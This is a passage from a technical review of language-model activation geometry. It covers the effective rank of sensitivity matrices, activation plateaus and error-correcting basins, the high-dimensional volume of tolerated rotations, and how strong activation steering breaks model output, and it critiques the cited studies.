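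The figures for the two larger models are less certain. Computing F exactly required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximated it within a 50-dimensional subspace chosen to capture its largest eigenvalues. The resulting effective ranks could not exceed 50, and they omit any sensitivity outside that subspace. If the omitted directions in Llama-3-8B held 10% of the total sensitivity, spread evenly, the effective rank at layer 8 would be about 12 instead of 4.3, which is still only about 0.3% of the 4,096 dimensions.

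### Why the count changes when inputs are combined

Suppose a model's activation space has three dimensions, x, y and z, and the model processes three kinds of text. For each kind, the output is sensitive to exactly one direction.

| Kind of text | Share of texts | Sensitivity to x | Sensitivity to y | Sensitivity to z | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
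| Code | 49.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal notices | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all texts | | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 2.01 |

Each text has one active direction, the average Fisher matrix has an effective rank of about 2, and each of the three directions is active for some text. So 1, 2 and 3 are all correct counts, depending on the method of counting. The counts can differ much more in a real model. If a thousand kinds of text each used a different direction equally often, the count would be 1 for each text and 1,000 for the average matrix.

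Averaging can also hide a direction that strongly affects the output for only a few texts. Moving a distance of 1 along z changes the output for legal notices by about 0.5 nats, but the average change over all texts is only 0.0005 nats. A researcher who kept only the two leading directions of the average would miss z, even though it is the only direction that affects the output for legal notices.

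Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, estimated the average Fisher matrix for middle layers of several models. The 128 most sensitive directions accounted for 53% to 58% of the total sensitivity in GPT-2 models, and over 99% in Mistral-7B and two models with 14 billion parameters. But Bell used only 200 samples for the larger models and 2,000 for the smaller ones. Each sample contributes one direction, so the larger models' estimates could span at most 200 dimensions, and the top 128 had to account for at least 64% of the total. Bell also found that the leading directions changed when he split the samples in half. The results for the larger models therefore don't show that the same 128 directions matter across texts.

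### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka define a layer's causal dimensionality, κ, as the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ over texts. Unlike F, JᵀJ weights the scores of all tokens equally, so κ includes directions that affect only the scores of tokens the model would almost never choose. Both the equal weighting and the averaging can make κ larger than the counts at single activations.

They estimated that κ is about 1,990 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, or 86% of the layer's 2,304 dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary directions are called features, and did not compute any Jacobians because an exact calculation would take about 2,300 backward passes per text. For each feature, they multiplied its strength by the derivative of the change in output with respect to that strength, then averaged the size of the product over texts. This method, called attribution patching,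 estimates the effect of editing the feature directly. On 1,000 features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results of actual edits.

They set a threshold that the top 2% of features passed in the smallest dictionary, then applied it to larger ones.

| Features in the dictionary | Features above the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
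| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features above the threshold grew 4.35-fold, while the number active on at least some text grew 15.6-fold. Sarkar and Deka took this as a sign that the number above the threshold approaches a limit. They fitted the curve N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)) to the last four rows, where m is the dictionary size and τ sets how quickly the curve levels off.

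These data are weak evidence for a limit near 1,990. The last doubling of the dictionary nearly doubled the count, so the leveling off comes mostly from the choice of curve to fit. Sarkar and Deka's two 95% confidence intervals run from 0 to 4,225 and from 545 to 5,130, and both include values above the maximum possible κ of 2,304. The participation ratio, a different summary of the same scores, was about 280.

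More fundamentally, features aren't independent directions. Several can point almost the same way, and in a separate set of dictionaries the count reached 28,801, more than twelve times the number of dimensions. The count also depends on the autoencoder. It rose from 328 to 3,040 when a random matrix replaced the part that decides which features are active, although Gemma itself had not changed. In an artificial test with 50 known influential directions in 64 dimensions, the learned features matched none of them in any of 24 runs.

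The comparisons across layers and model sizes don't measure κ either. Sarkar and Deka reset the threshold to the top 2% of features each time, so they always counted 328 of 16,384 features, both at each of eight layers and in Gemma-2-9B. The threshold fell 20-fold from layer 1 to layer 23, so a fixed one would have given very different counts. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores, 336 features passed, which suggests that the two score distributions are similar near the top but doesn't show that the models have the same causal dimensionality.

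The slower growth in the number of influential features is better supported, but only at fairly strict thresholds. With a threshold one-tenth as high, that number grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. Sarkar and Deka report that the result failed the robustness test they had specified in advance.

### Low-variance directions can still matter

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* took each activation and removed the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the model's predicted token. It then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the rest varied most across prompts, and repeated the analysis on what was left to get a second group of directions. The remainder covered thousands of dimensions.

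On 224 prompts with one-token answers, ten instruction-tuned models had an average participation ratio of 4.0 for the first group and 10.5 for the second. The remainder had a ratio between 33 and 65. None of these ratios grew systematically with width. For the remainder, the two widest models (d = 8,192) had ratios of 36 and 43, while the two narrowest (d = 2,880) had ratios of 48 and 65.

These numbers measure variance, so they describe the occupied region, not the active directions. They also depend on the prompts, which were 14 questions, each worded 16 ways. On open-ended prompts, the average for the first group rose to 13.6. Extra width doesn't seem to spread these activations over more dimensions, but a more varied collection of texts could give much larger numbers.

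The study changed each part separately and measured the effect on the output. At an early layer, scrambling the remainder without changing its length moved the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats on average, while rotating the first group's component moved it by only 0.05 nats. So directions with little variance can have a large combined effect. This doesn't mean each one is more influential, because the remainder has thousands of dimensions and the first group has about four. Halving the remainder's length without changing its direction also moved the distribution by only 0.05 nats.

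Rotations at about 70% of the model's depth, repeated at every generated token, gave different results. Among the outputs that changed, rotating the first group left an average of 1.2 tokens unchanged before the first difference, compared with 5.6 for the second group and 6.5 for the leading directions of the remainder. The study concludes that models separate directions that affect the immediate output from those that affect later text. A simpler explanation is that the last two rotations have weaker effects, because a small disturbance that doesn't change the model's top choice at one token may still change it at a later one. If the chance of a change were 15% per token, the average delay would be 5.7 tokens.

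Counts based on the next token alone, however, may miss directions that affect only later text. J and F, as defined here, cover only the next token, but later positions also depend on the current one through attention. Including later outputs adds rows to J, which can shrink its null space but not enlarge it.

### Why active directions and intrinsic dimension can disagree

Bell uses one matrix for the spread of natural activations and another for the sensitivity of the output, and neither determines the other.

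The number of active directions can equal the intrinsic dimension of the natural activations even when the directions themselves differ. In the toy model, the circle of natural activations has intrinsic dimension 1, and x is the only active direction. At (1, 0, 0), the circle runs in the y direction, perpendicular to x, so a tiny step along it has no first-order effect on the output. The circle runs in the active direction at other points, such as (0, 1, 0).

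In GPT-2 small, Mabrok's TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked at 19, and Wang and colleagues found that F had an effective rank of 18 at layer 3. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Mabrok's estimates fell after the middle layers, while the effective rank of F rose to 131 by layer 11.

Rescaling also affects the two kinds of count differently. If a model multiplied one activation coordinate by 100 and its later layers divided it by 100, neither the model's behavior nor the true intrinsic dimension of a smooth set would change. But the sensitivity per unit step along that coordinate would fall by a factor of 10,000, which could change the effective rank of F considerably.

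To estimate how much ordinary variation along a direction changes the output, we can multiply the direction's sensitivity λ by the variance σ² of natural activations along it, then halve the result. A direction with σ² = 100 and λ = 0.0001 contributes about 0.005 nats, while one with σ² = 0.01 and λ = 10 contributes 0.05 nats. Natural variation along the second direction affects the output ten times as much, even though that direction would barely affect an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

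## How far can an activation move before the output changes?

The Fisher matrix predicts the effect of small changes to an activation. To study larger changes, researchers move the activation step by step, run the rest of the model each time and record how much the result changes. In GPT-2 small, an activation near the start of the model can turn about 40° toward a random vector before the output changes much. Beyond that angle, the output changes quickly. The tolerated region therefore spans a wide angle, but it fills almost none of the activation space.

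### Rotating an activation

Most of these experiments change an activation's direction and keep its length fixed. To rotate h toward a direction v, the researcher removes the component of v that lies along h and rescales the rest to length 1, which gives a vector u perpendicular to h. Rotating by an angle α then gives

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u.

For example, if h = (5, 0) and v = (1, 1), then u = (0, 1), and a 30° rotation gives (4.33, 2.5), which still has length 5. A 40° rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length, and a 60° rotation moves it by its full length.

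The researcher replaces h with h(α) during the run and plots the change in the result against α. The change can be measured as the KL divergence between the output distributions, or as the distance between the late-layer activations, with and without the rotation.

Keeping an activation's length fixed matters because changes in direction and length have different effects. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that, in Pythia models, small changes in direction damaged next-token prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length. But changes in length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, and other model families behaved differently.

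### Plateaus around natural activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) took activations from just before the second layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token excerpts of web text. They rotated each activation toward random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The KL divergence from the original output barely rose until the rotation reached about 40°, and they called this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from one of the random vectors instead, the output began to change immediately.

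In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak et al. (2024) moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" replacing "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed near either end of the line and jumped in between. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak et al. concluded that the first two prompts lie in different "stable regions" and the second two probably share one. They divided each curve of output change by its final value, so a steady slope could reflect a very small total change.

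Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps in output were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models the curves were almost straight, so the transformer architecture doesn't produce plateaus by itself. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

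Plateaus are also flatter, and their edges steeper, when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. To see how this can happen, suppose a point lies a fraction t of the way from one activation to another, and each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. After four layers, a point that started at 0.3 is at 0.005, and one that started at 0.7 is at 0.995. A small shift toward the nearer end, repeated at every layer, therefore produces two plateaus with a sharp boundary.

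Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that plateaus were shorter toward other natural activations than toward random vectors. They had expected this, because a step toward a natural activation should concentrate the change in relatively few features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Each direction was a target minus the starting activation, so a step along it also weakened whatever the starting activation represented. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, natural and random directions had almost the same effect, averaged over about 2 million tokens. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the original result.

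### Testing two directions at once

The theory behind these experiments starts from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly changes the readings along others. If 100 active features each shift an inactive feature's reading by 0.05, up or down at random, the total shift is typically about 0.5, half the reading of a feature active at strength 1.

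A model that computes with such readings needs a way to suppress the interference and keep the real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, tests one prediction of this theory, that a change concentrated on one feature should have more effect than a change of the same size spread over several.

The study used 33 contrastive directions. Each is the average difference in activations between two matched prompts, taken over at least 30 pairs. For gender, one pair was "He ran home" and "She ran home". Other directions covered concepts such as wealth and verb tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The study formed 318 pairs of nearly perpendicular directions from these.

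For each pair, they rotated 30 activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward the first direction, the second, and a range of mixtures of the two, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median change passes a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair, at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. A single threshold for all pairs had failed because some directions had up to 70 times as much effect as others.

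Let u₁ and u₂ be the two directions, adjusted to be perpendicular to each other and to the activation, with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture points along cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, where φ sets the proportions, and breaks the plateau at α(φ). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for the exponent p that best fits

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This equation follows if the response depends on Σ wᵢ|fᵢ·v|^p, where v is the change to the activation, the fᵢ are feature directions and the wᵢ are their weights. It describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges toward a rectangle as p grows. At larger p, mixtures have to go further to break the plateau. If each direction alone breaks it at 20°, an even mixture also breaks it at 20° when p = 2, but at 21° when p = 2.3 and 23° when p = 3, with a limit of 29° for very large p.

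| Directions | Where they come from | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | Matched prompts that differ in one concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 33 most active dictionary directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | A search for directions with a large effect on a later layer | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random difference | Randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
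| Random | Uniform over all directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal component | Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The random-difference directions are the most useful control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive ones but without a shared concept. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The result held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of response, and when they added vectors instead of rotating. The median exponents in all these tests were between 2.11 and 2.50. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

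The pattern is consistent, but the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an activation has to move only about 5% further along an even mixture than along a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the exponent for the model's true features is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate those features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. Using directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features lowered the exponents to between 2.3 and 2.6. This makes their argument plausible, but the network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use it to estimate how far the exponents measured in real models fall below those of the true features.

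The exponent p also depends on the size of the rotation. For very small rotations, p is generally 2 in any smooth model, because the response then follows a quadratic formula like the one for the Fisher matrix. An exponent above 2 appears at larger rotations, so an analysis of tiny steps would miss it.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

When p = 2, the response along a unit direction u depends only on uᵀAu, where A = Σ wᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ. The matrix A is d × d, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, no matter how many features the sum includes. It can therefore assign separate sensitivities to at most d perpendicular directions, which is too few if the model has more than d features.

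The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue form a subspace, so if two features both produce the strongest possible response, every mixture of them with the same length does too. If their weights differ, some mixtures have more effect than the weaker feature. For example, an even mixture of perpendicular features with weights 4 and 1 gives 2.5. Either way, the model can't respond more strongly to every feature than to every mixture.

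An exponent above 2 removes this restriction but may still not make every feature stand out. Suppose three features with equal weights lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°.

| p | Σ\|fᵢ·u\|^p along a feature | The same sum halfway between two features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

The features stand out only if p is above 4. The exponent needed depends on how crowded the features are, so a measured value of 2.3 agrees with the theory's prediction but doesn't show that a model can protect all its features from interference.

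A high exponent also doesn't mean that the output is especially sensitive to a direction. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, found that contrastive directions broke plateaus at much smaller angles than random ones, while directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones. The most active autoencoder directions later had exponents above 2. These findings are compatible because the exponent compares directions with mixtures of those same directions, not with other kinds of direction.

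Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later applied their test to directions from the J-lens, a method that assigns a direction to each vocabulary token, in Qwen3.6-27B. The exponents suggested that these directions aren't special to the model. Since the J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, they lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and their test.

### Basins and barriers

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied full circles instead of short arcs. In their method, the spherical probe, they rotate an activation through 360° at constant length, pass every point on the circle through one or more layers and examine the closed curve that comes out. They used it on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In some experiments, they removed all context except the beginning-of-text token to isolate the feed-forward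 parts, which they consider mainly responsible for the effect.

They first measured how much the layers lengthen each point on the circle. At most intermediate layers, natural activations grew moderately and the points around them formed a low-growth basin. Points outside the basin grew much more. Within the basin, the natural activation often grew slightly more than the points next to it.

Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with two kinds of synthetic ones. Gaussian activations had the same mean and covariance as natural activations, while shuffled activations took each coordinate from a different natural activation. Both kinds were inside the basin, but at many layers they shrank while natural activations grew. The researchers measured how well growth alone separates natural from synthetic activations using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation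 scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Model | Best layer, natural against Gaussian | Worst layer reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 |

So matching the mean and covariance of natural activations isn't enough to make a synthetic activation behave like one. But the separation between natural and synthetic activations depends heavily on the layer, and the best values slightly overstate it because each is the highest of 13 to 15 layers, measured on 128 activations of each kind.

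*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had built activations from the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder and reached a similar conclusion. Copying the statistics and geometry of those directions made the synthetic activations behave more like natural ones, but they still lacked the characteristic plateaus.

Finlayson and colleagues also measured speed, which is how far the output of a block of layers moves per degree of rotation around a circle of activations. Where speed is low, the layers compress that part of the circle relative to the rest. When the circle passed through two natural activations, they usually lay in separate low-speed basins with a high-speed barrier between them, while two synthetic activations usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.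 These differences appeared over several layers, but a single layer's speed profile didn't distinguish the two kinds of activation.

As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves activations into more natural regions. The evidence is indirect, because two activations can grow at the same rate and still differ in most other respects.

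They also propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the activation of the reply's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?" The activations of later tokens then lay in the refusal basin too, though this would probably happen in any reply that began as a refusal.

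A more quantitative test used a vector from English to Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. Along it, activations in one basin produced English tokens and those in the next produced Chinese tokens. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that a fixed steering strength would sometimes undershoot or overshoot the second basin, so they chose a strength for each activation that put it at the point of lowest speed.

On 10,000 tokens from web pages, this reduced the share of predictions that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% with the best fixed strength to 6.6%. Choosing the best strength for each token after seeing the results gave 3.9%. On Wikipedia text, the source of the tuning data, the share fell only from 11.2% to 10.6%. The basins therefore help predict a good steering strength, but a well-tuned fixed strength works almost as well.

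### Error correction or something simpler?

Plateaus in GPT-2 Large don't require normalization. They persist after fine-tuning has removed all the normalization layers, whereas holding the feed-forward updates fixed eliminates them. In Llama-style models, the first normalization after a rotation can't hide the rotation, because the original and rotated activations have the same length and the layer rescales them equally. Normalization in later layers of these models could still contribute to plateaus.

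The conversion of activations into probabilities doesn't seem to be the cause either. In the discussion of *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim reported that the difference between natural and random directions disappeared when he changed activations at the 12th layer instead of the 2nd. The plateaus also appear in the distances between late-layer activations, before the model calculates any probabilities.

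Another possibility is dilution. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so a change that keeps its original size becomes a smaller part of the total. If an activation grows tenfold, a small change that remains intact rotates it only about a tenth as much. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered activations returned toward 1 over later layers, which dilution could explain. But the difference between the two activations also shrank exponentially along the injected direction, so later layers must have canceled part of the change.

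Such cancellation may be a side effect of how layers normally work rather than a response to errors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that in five of seven major families of open models, layers routinely correct part of the previous layer's output on nearly all tokens of ordinary text. Dilution and proportional cancellation would reduce small and large changes by the same factor, so they can't produce a plateau with a steep edge.

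Heimersheim acknowledged that his comparison of natural and random starting points might only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A commenter on his post argued that any accurate model should have plateaus, with or without superposition. For instance, changing the solved examples in a prompt slightly alters the activations for the next question, but shouldn't alter a correct answer. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive to small changes, but not how that insensitivity is achieved.

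One possible mechanism is a threshold that suppresses small components of an activation and passes large ones. *In search of natural features* (2026) looked for such thresholds in a version of GPT-2 small without normalization. It scored each direction by how much more a feed-forward layer amplifies a change along it when the activation's component in that direction is already large than when it is small. Directions from sparse autoencoders scored higher than those of natural activations. But a step-by-step search for higher scores led from over 100,000 starting points to the same four directions, associated with "the", whitespace, word fragments and abstract nouns. These preliminary results support a role for thresholds, but the highest-scoring directions don't seem to correspond to thousands of separately protected features.

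Trained models therefore seem to suppress small changes actively, and normalization is probably not the main reason. The evidence that this suppression serves to protect individual features is weaker. It rests mainly on exponents slightly above 2, and a mechanism that returns activations to a curved region they normally occupy might produce similar results.

### A wide angle with almost no volume

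Suppose an activation tolerates rotations of up to 45° in every direction. To find what share of all directions this covers, note that the directions at exactly an angle φ from the activation form a sphere of radius sin φ with d − 2 dimensions. Their share is therefore proportional to sin^(d−2) φ. Adding up the shares from 0 to θ gives, for large d and θ not too close to 90°,

share ≈ sin^(d−1) θ / (cos θ · √(2πd)).

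With d = 4,096 and θ = 45°, the numerator is 2^−2,047.5, or about 10^−616.4, and the denominator is about 113. The share is therefore about 10^−618.

| Largest tolerated angle | Share of directions in 3 dimensions | Share in 4,096 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 7% | 10^−1,235 |
| 45° | 15% | 10^−618 |
| 60° | 25% | 10^−258 |
| 80° | 41% | 2 × 10^−29 |
| 89° | 49% | 13% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |

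The shares are so small because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, about three-quarters of all directions are at an angle between 89° and 91° to it. Even in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, a 40° plateau would cover only about 10^−149 of all directions.

Covering the sphere would take at least 10^618 regions with a 45° radius. There are about that many possible strings of 121 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, so in principle there are enough texts for every region. But natural activations concentrate in a small part of the space. Schulte and Rügamer measured an average cosine similarity of 0.2 between them in Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to an angle of about 78°. A 45° plateau would therefore extend more than halfway from one typical natural activation to another, even though its volume is negligible.

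As with a ball's radius, a small change in the tolerated angle greatly changes the volume. Reducing the angle from 45° to 44° shrinks the region by a factor of about 4 × 10^31. If the tolerated angle were 46° in one direction in a million and 45° in all the others, those rare directions would account for almost the entire volume. The volume would then be almost useless for estimating the tolerated angle in a typical direction, or in the few directions someone might use for steering. An angle measured along a chosen direction is more informative. In Qwen3, for example, rotating about 20° from English toward Mandarin was enough to make roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

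## What happens when steering takes activations off the natural distribution?

Strong enough steering usually ruins a model's text. Experiments on a few simple concepts suggest that keeping steered activations within the region that natural activations occupy avoids some of the damage. But most steering studies measure only steering strength and output quality, so they can't show that leaving this region causes the damage.

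### From no effect to broken text

As steering strength grows, the output usually changes little at first, then shifts toward the intended behavior, and finally loses fluency and accuracy.

Steering can have little effect on behavior at low strengths even without a threshold. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements while steering it toward one of five personas, such as a narcissist. The log-odds of the answer that fit the persona rose roughly linearly with steering strength. If each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, a probability of 2% becomes 13%, 53% and 89% after one, two and three units. Examples in the prompt added to the same log-odds, so steering changed how many examples the model needed before it adopted the persona.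 The linear relationship held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two.

Coherence can collapse quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once and scored the coherence of 313 responses from 0 to 100. All 313 scored above 50 at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait became more visible at low strengths and then faded at higher ones, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

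Accuracy tends to fall along with coherence. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were 30–35% accurate on their least coherent responses and 70–90% accurate on their most coherent ones. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30, so coherence doesn't reliably predict whether a particular answer is right.

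The same steering strength has different effects in different models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The effect in a Gemma model was largest at a coefficient of 2,000, while some conditions in a Qwen model degraded at 500. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) therefore states strength relative to the average activation length, and reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation.

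### Three separate failures

An activation is off-distribution if few natural activations lie near it. Output is incoherent if it doesn't make sense as a response to the prompt. Steering is ineffective if the target behavior doesn't change. Each of these can happen without the other two.

Successful steering is often off-distribution. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation turns the activation by 45° and makes it 41% longer. Natural activations keep to a narrow band of lengths, so this probably takes it outside the occupied region, yet steering at about this strength can work. (That no prompt produces the steered activation exactly is a much weaker fact, since it is also true of tiny changes.)

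A natural activation can produce incoherent output when it is placed in the wrong context. For example, if a researcher replaces the final activation of a question about cooking with one from a legal contract, the next word will probably fit the contract and make no sense after the question.

Steering can also be ineffective while the text stays fluent. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, and in the models that responded, steering usually worked at only one layer or a few. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tested Gemma-2-9B on a two-way choice between psychopathic and ordinary answers. The usual difference-of-averages vector raised the rate of intended choices only from 50% to 53%. Vectors they trained for the task reached 97–99%, so the weak result came from the original vector rather than the model. According to *Predicting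 Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), such failures can occur when a layer contains information about a concept in a form that doesn't line up with the model's output.

A single score for successful steering can also hide which failure occurred, because it can be close to zero both when steering is too weak and when it breaks the text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* counted responses that were both harmful and coherent. Only one response qualified at strength 1, because steering had barely changed the model. At strength 5, no more than four could qualify, because nearly all the text was broken.

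### Validity decay

Xu and colleagues tried to separate the intended effect from the damage. For each prompt they used a matched pair of answers, one that expresses the target concept (A₊) and one that expresses its opposite (A₋). They then measured two quantities:

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

An example of such a pair is a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference rises when the model favors the positive review, and utility rises when the two reviews together become more likely.

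In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference changed almost linearly with the steering factor m near m = 0, then the curve bent and flattened out. Utility was highest near m = 0, declined in both directions and eventually leveled off. The curves had much the same shape when the researchers scaled a change to the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues propose that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the natural ones. They call this reliability validity, and describe its average with a decay factor

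D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the point at which the steering line meets the region of natural activations, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative m each have their own m₀, L and p. Preference is then (am + c)·D(m) + b, and utility is c′·D(m) + b′, where the other letters are constants. Steering pushes preference up through the term am, while D(m) shrinks the result.

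The table gives an example with m₀ = 0, L = 4, a = 1 and the constants c and b set to zero.

| m | D(m), p = ½ | Preference, p = ½ | D(m), p = 1 | Preference, p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Preference grows without limit when p is below ½, approaches a ceiling of 2 when p = ½, and peaks at m = 2 before falling when p = 1. The formula can therefore match most smooth curves that start out straight.

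Xu and colleagues assume that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional set, that validity falls with distance from it, and that this drop causes most of the damage. They also assume that the steering vector has almost no direct effect on utility. They fit only the constants, up to nine for each preference curve and eight for each utility curve. The fits are close, with R² above 0.95 in most cases and 0.83 in the worst. The fits are also mostly close on held-out questions, but the researchers refitted the constants for those questions, so this doesn't test whether the formula predicts new data.

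Xu and colleagues never measured how far the steered activations were from natural ones. Their fits show that the curves have a certain shape, but other causes could also produce it. In some cases a little steering increased utility. They suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold", but an unsteered activation is natural by definition, so in these cases validity can't simply mean closeness to natural activations. The utility measure also counts everything except two particular answers as a failure, so a fluent review in different words lowers the measured utility.

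Taimeskhanov and colleagues find a similar loss of quality in a model where no activation is invalid. In their simplified transformer, the scores are a linear function of the activation, and steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) before rescaling the total to 1. M(z) is larger for tokens more typical of the target concept. Suppose three tokens have M = 2, 1 and 0 and start at 1%, 9% and 90%. The middle token rises to 32% at α ≈ 2.25, then falls to 6% at α = 5, where the first token has 94%. The probability of most tokens rises and then falls in this way, and at high strengths the model produces almost only the few tokens with the largest M. When real models repeat one word under steering, the cause could be the same.

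Normalization probably explains why the curves flatten out. When αv is much longer than h, the sum h + αv points almost exactly along v, whatever the text was. Normalization discards the sum's length, so increasing α further barely changes the input to the later layers.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change an activation's distance from natural ones without changing the strength of the intended effect. Increasing the steering strength changes both. In Qwen3.6-27B, for example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering moved activations steadily further as its coefficient grew and made the text less predictable at high coefficients. This pattern would be expected under either explanation.

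### Following the curve instead of cutting across it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two steering paths between the same endpoints, one along the natural activations and one in a straight line. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

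They averaged the layer-28 activations of all prompts with the same answer, which gave one point per weekday, month, letter or age. They then reduced these points to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through them in their known order. This curve, their activation manifold, was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

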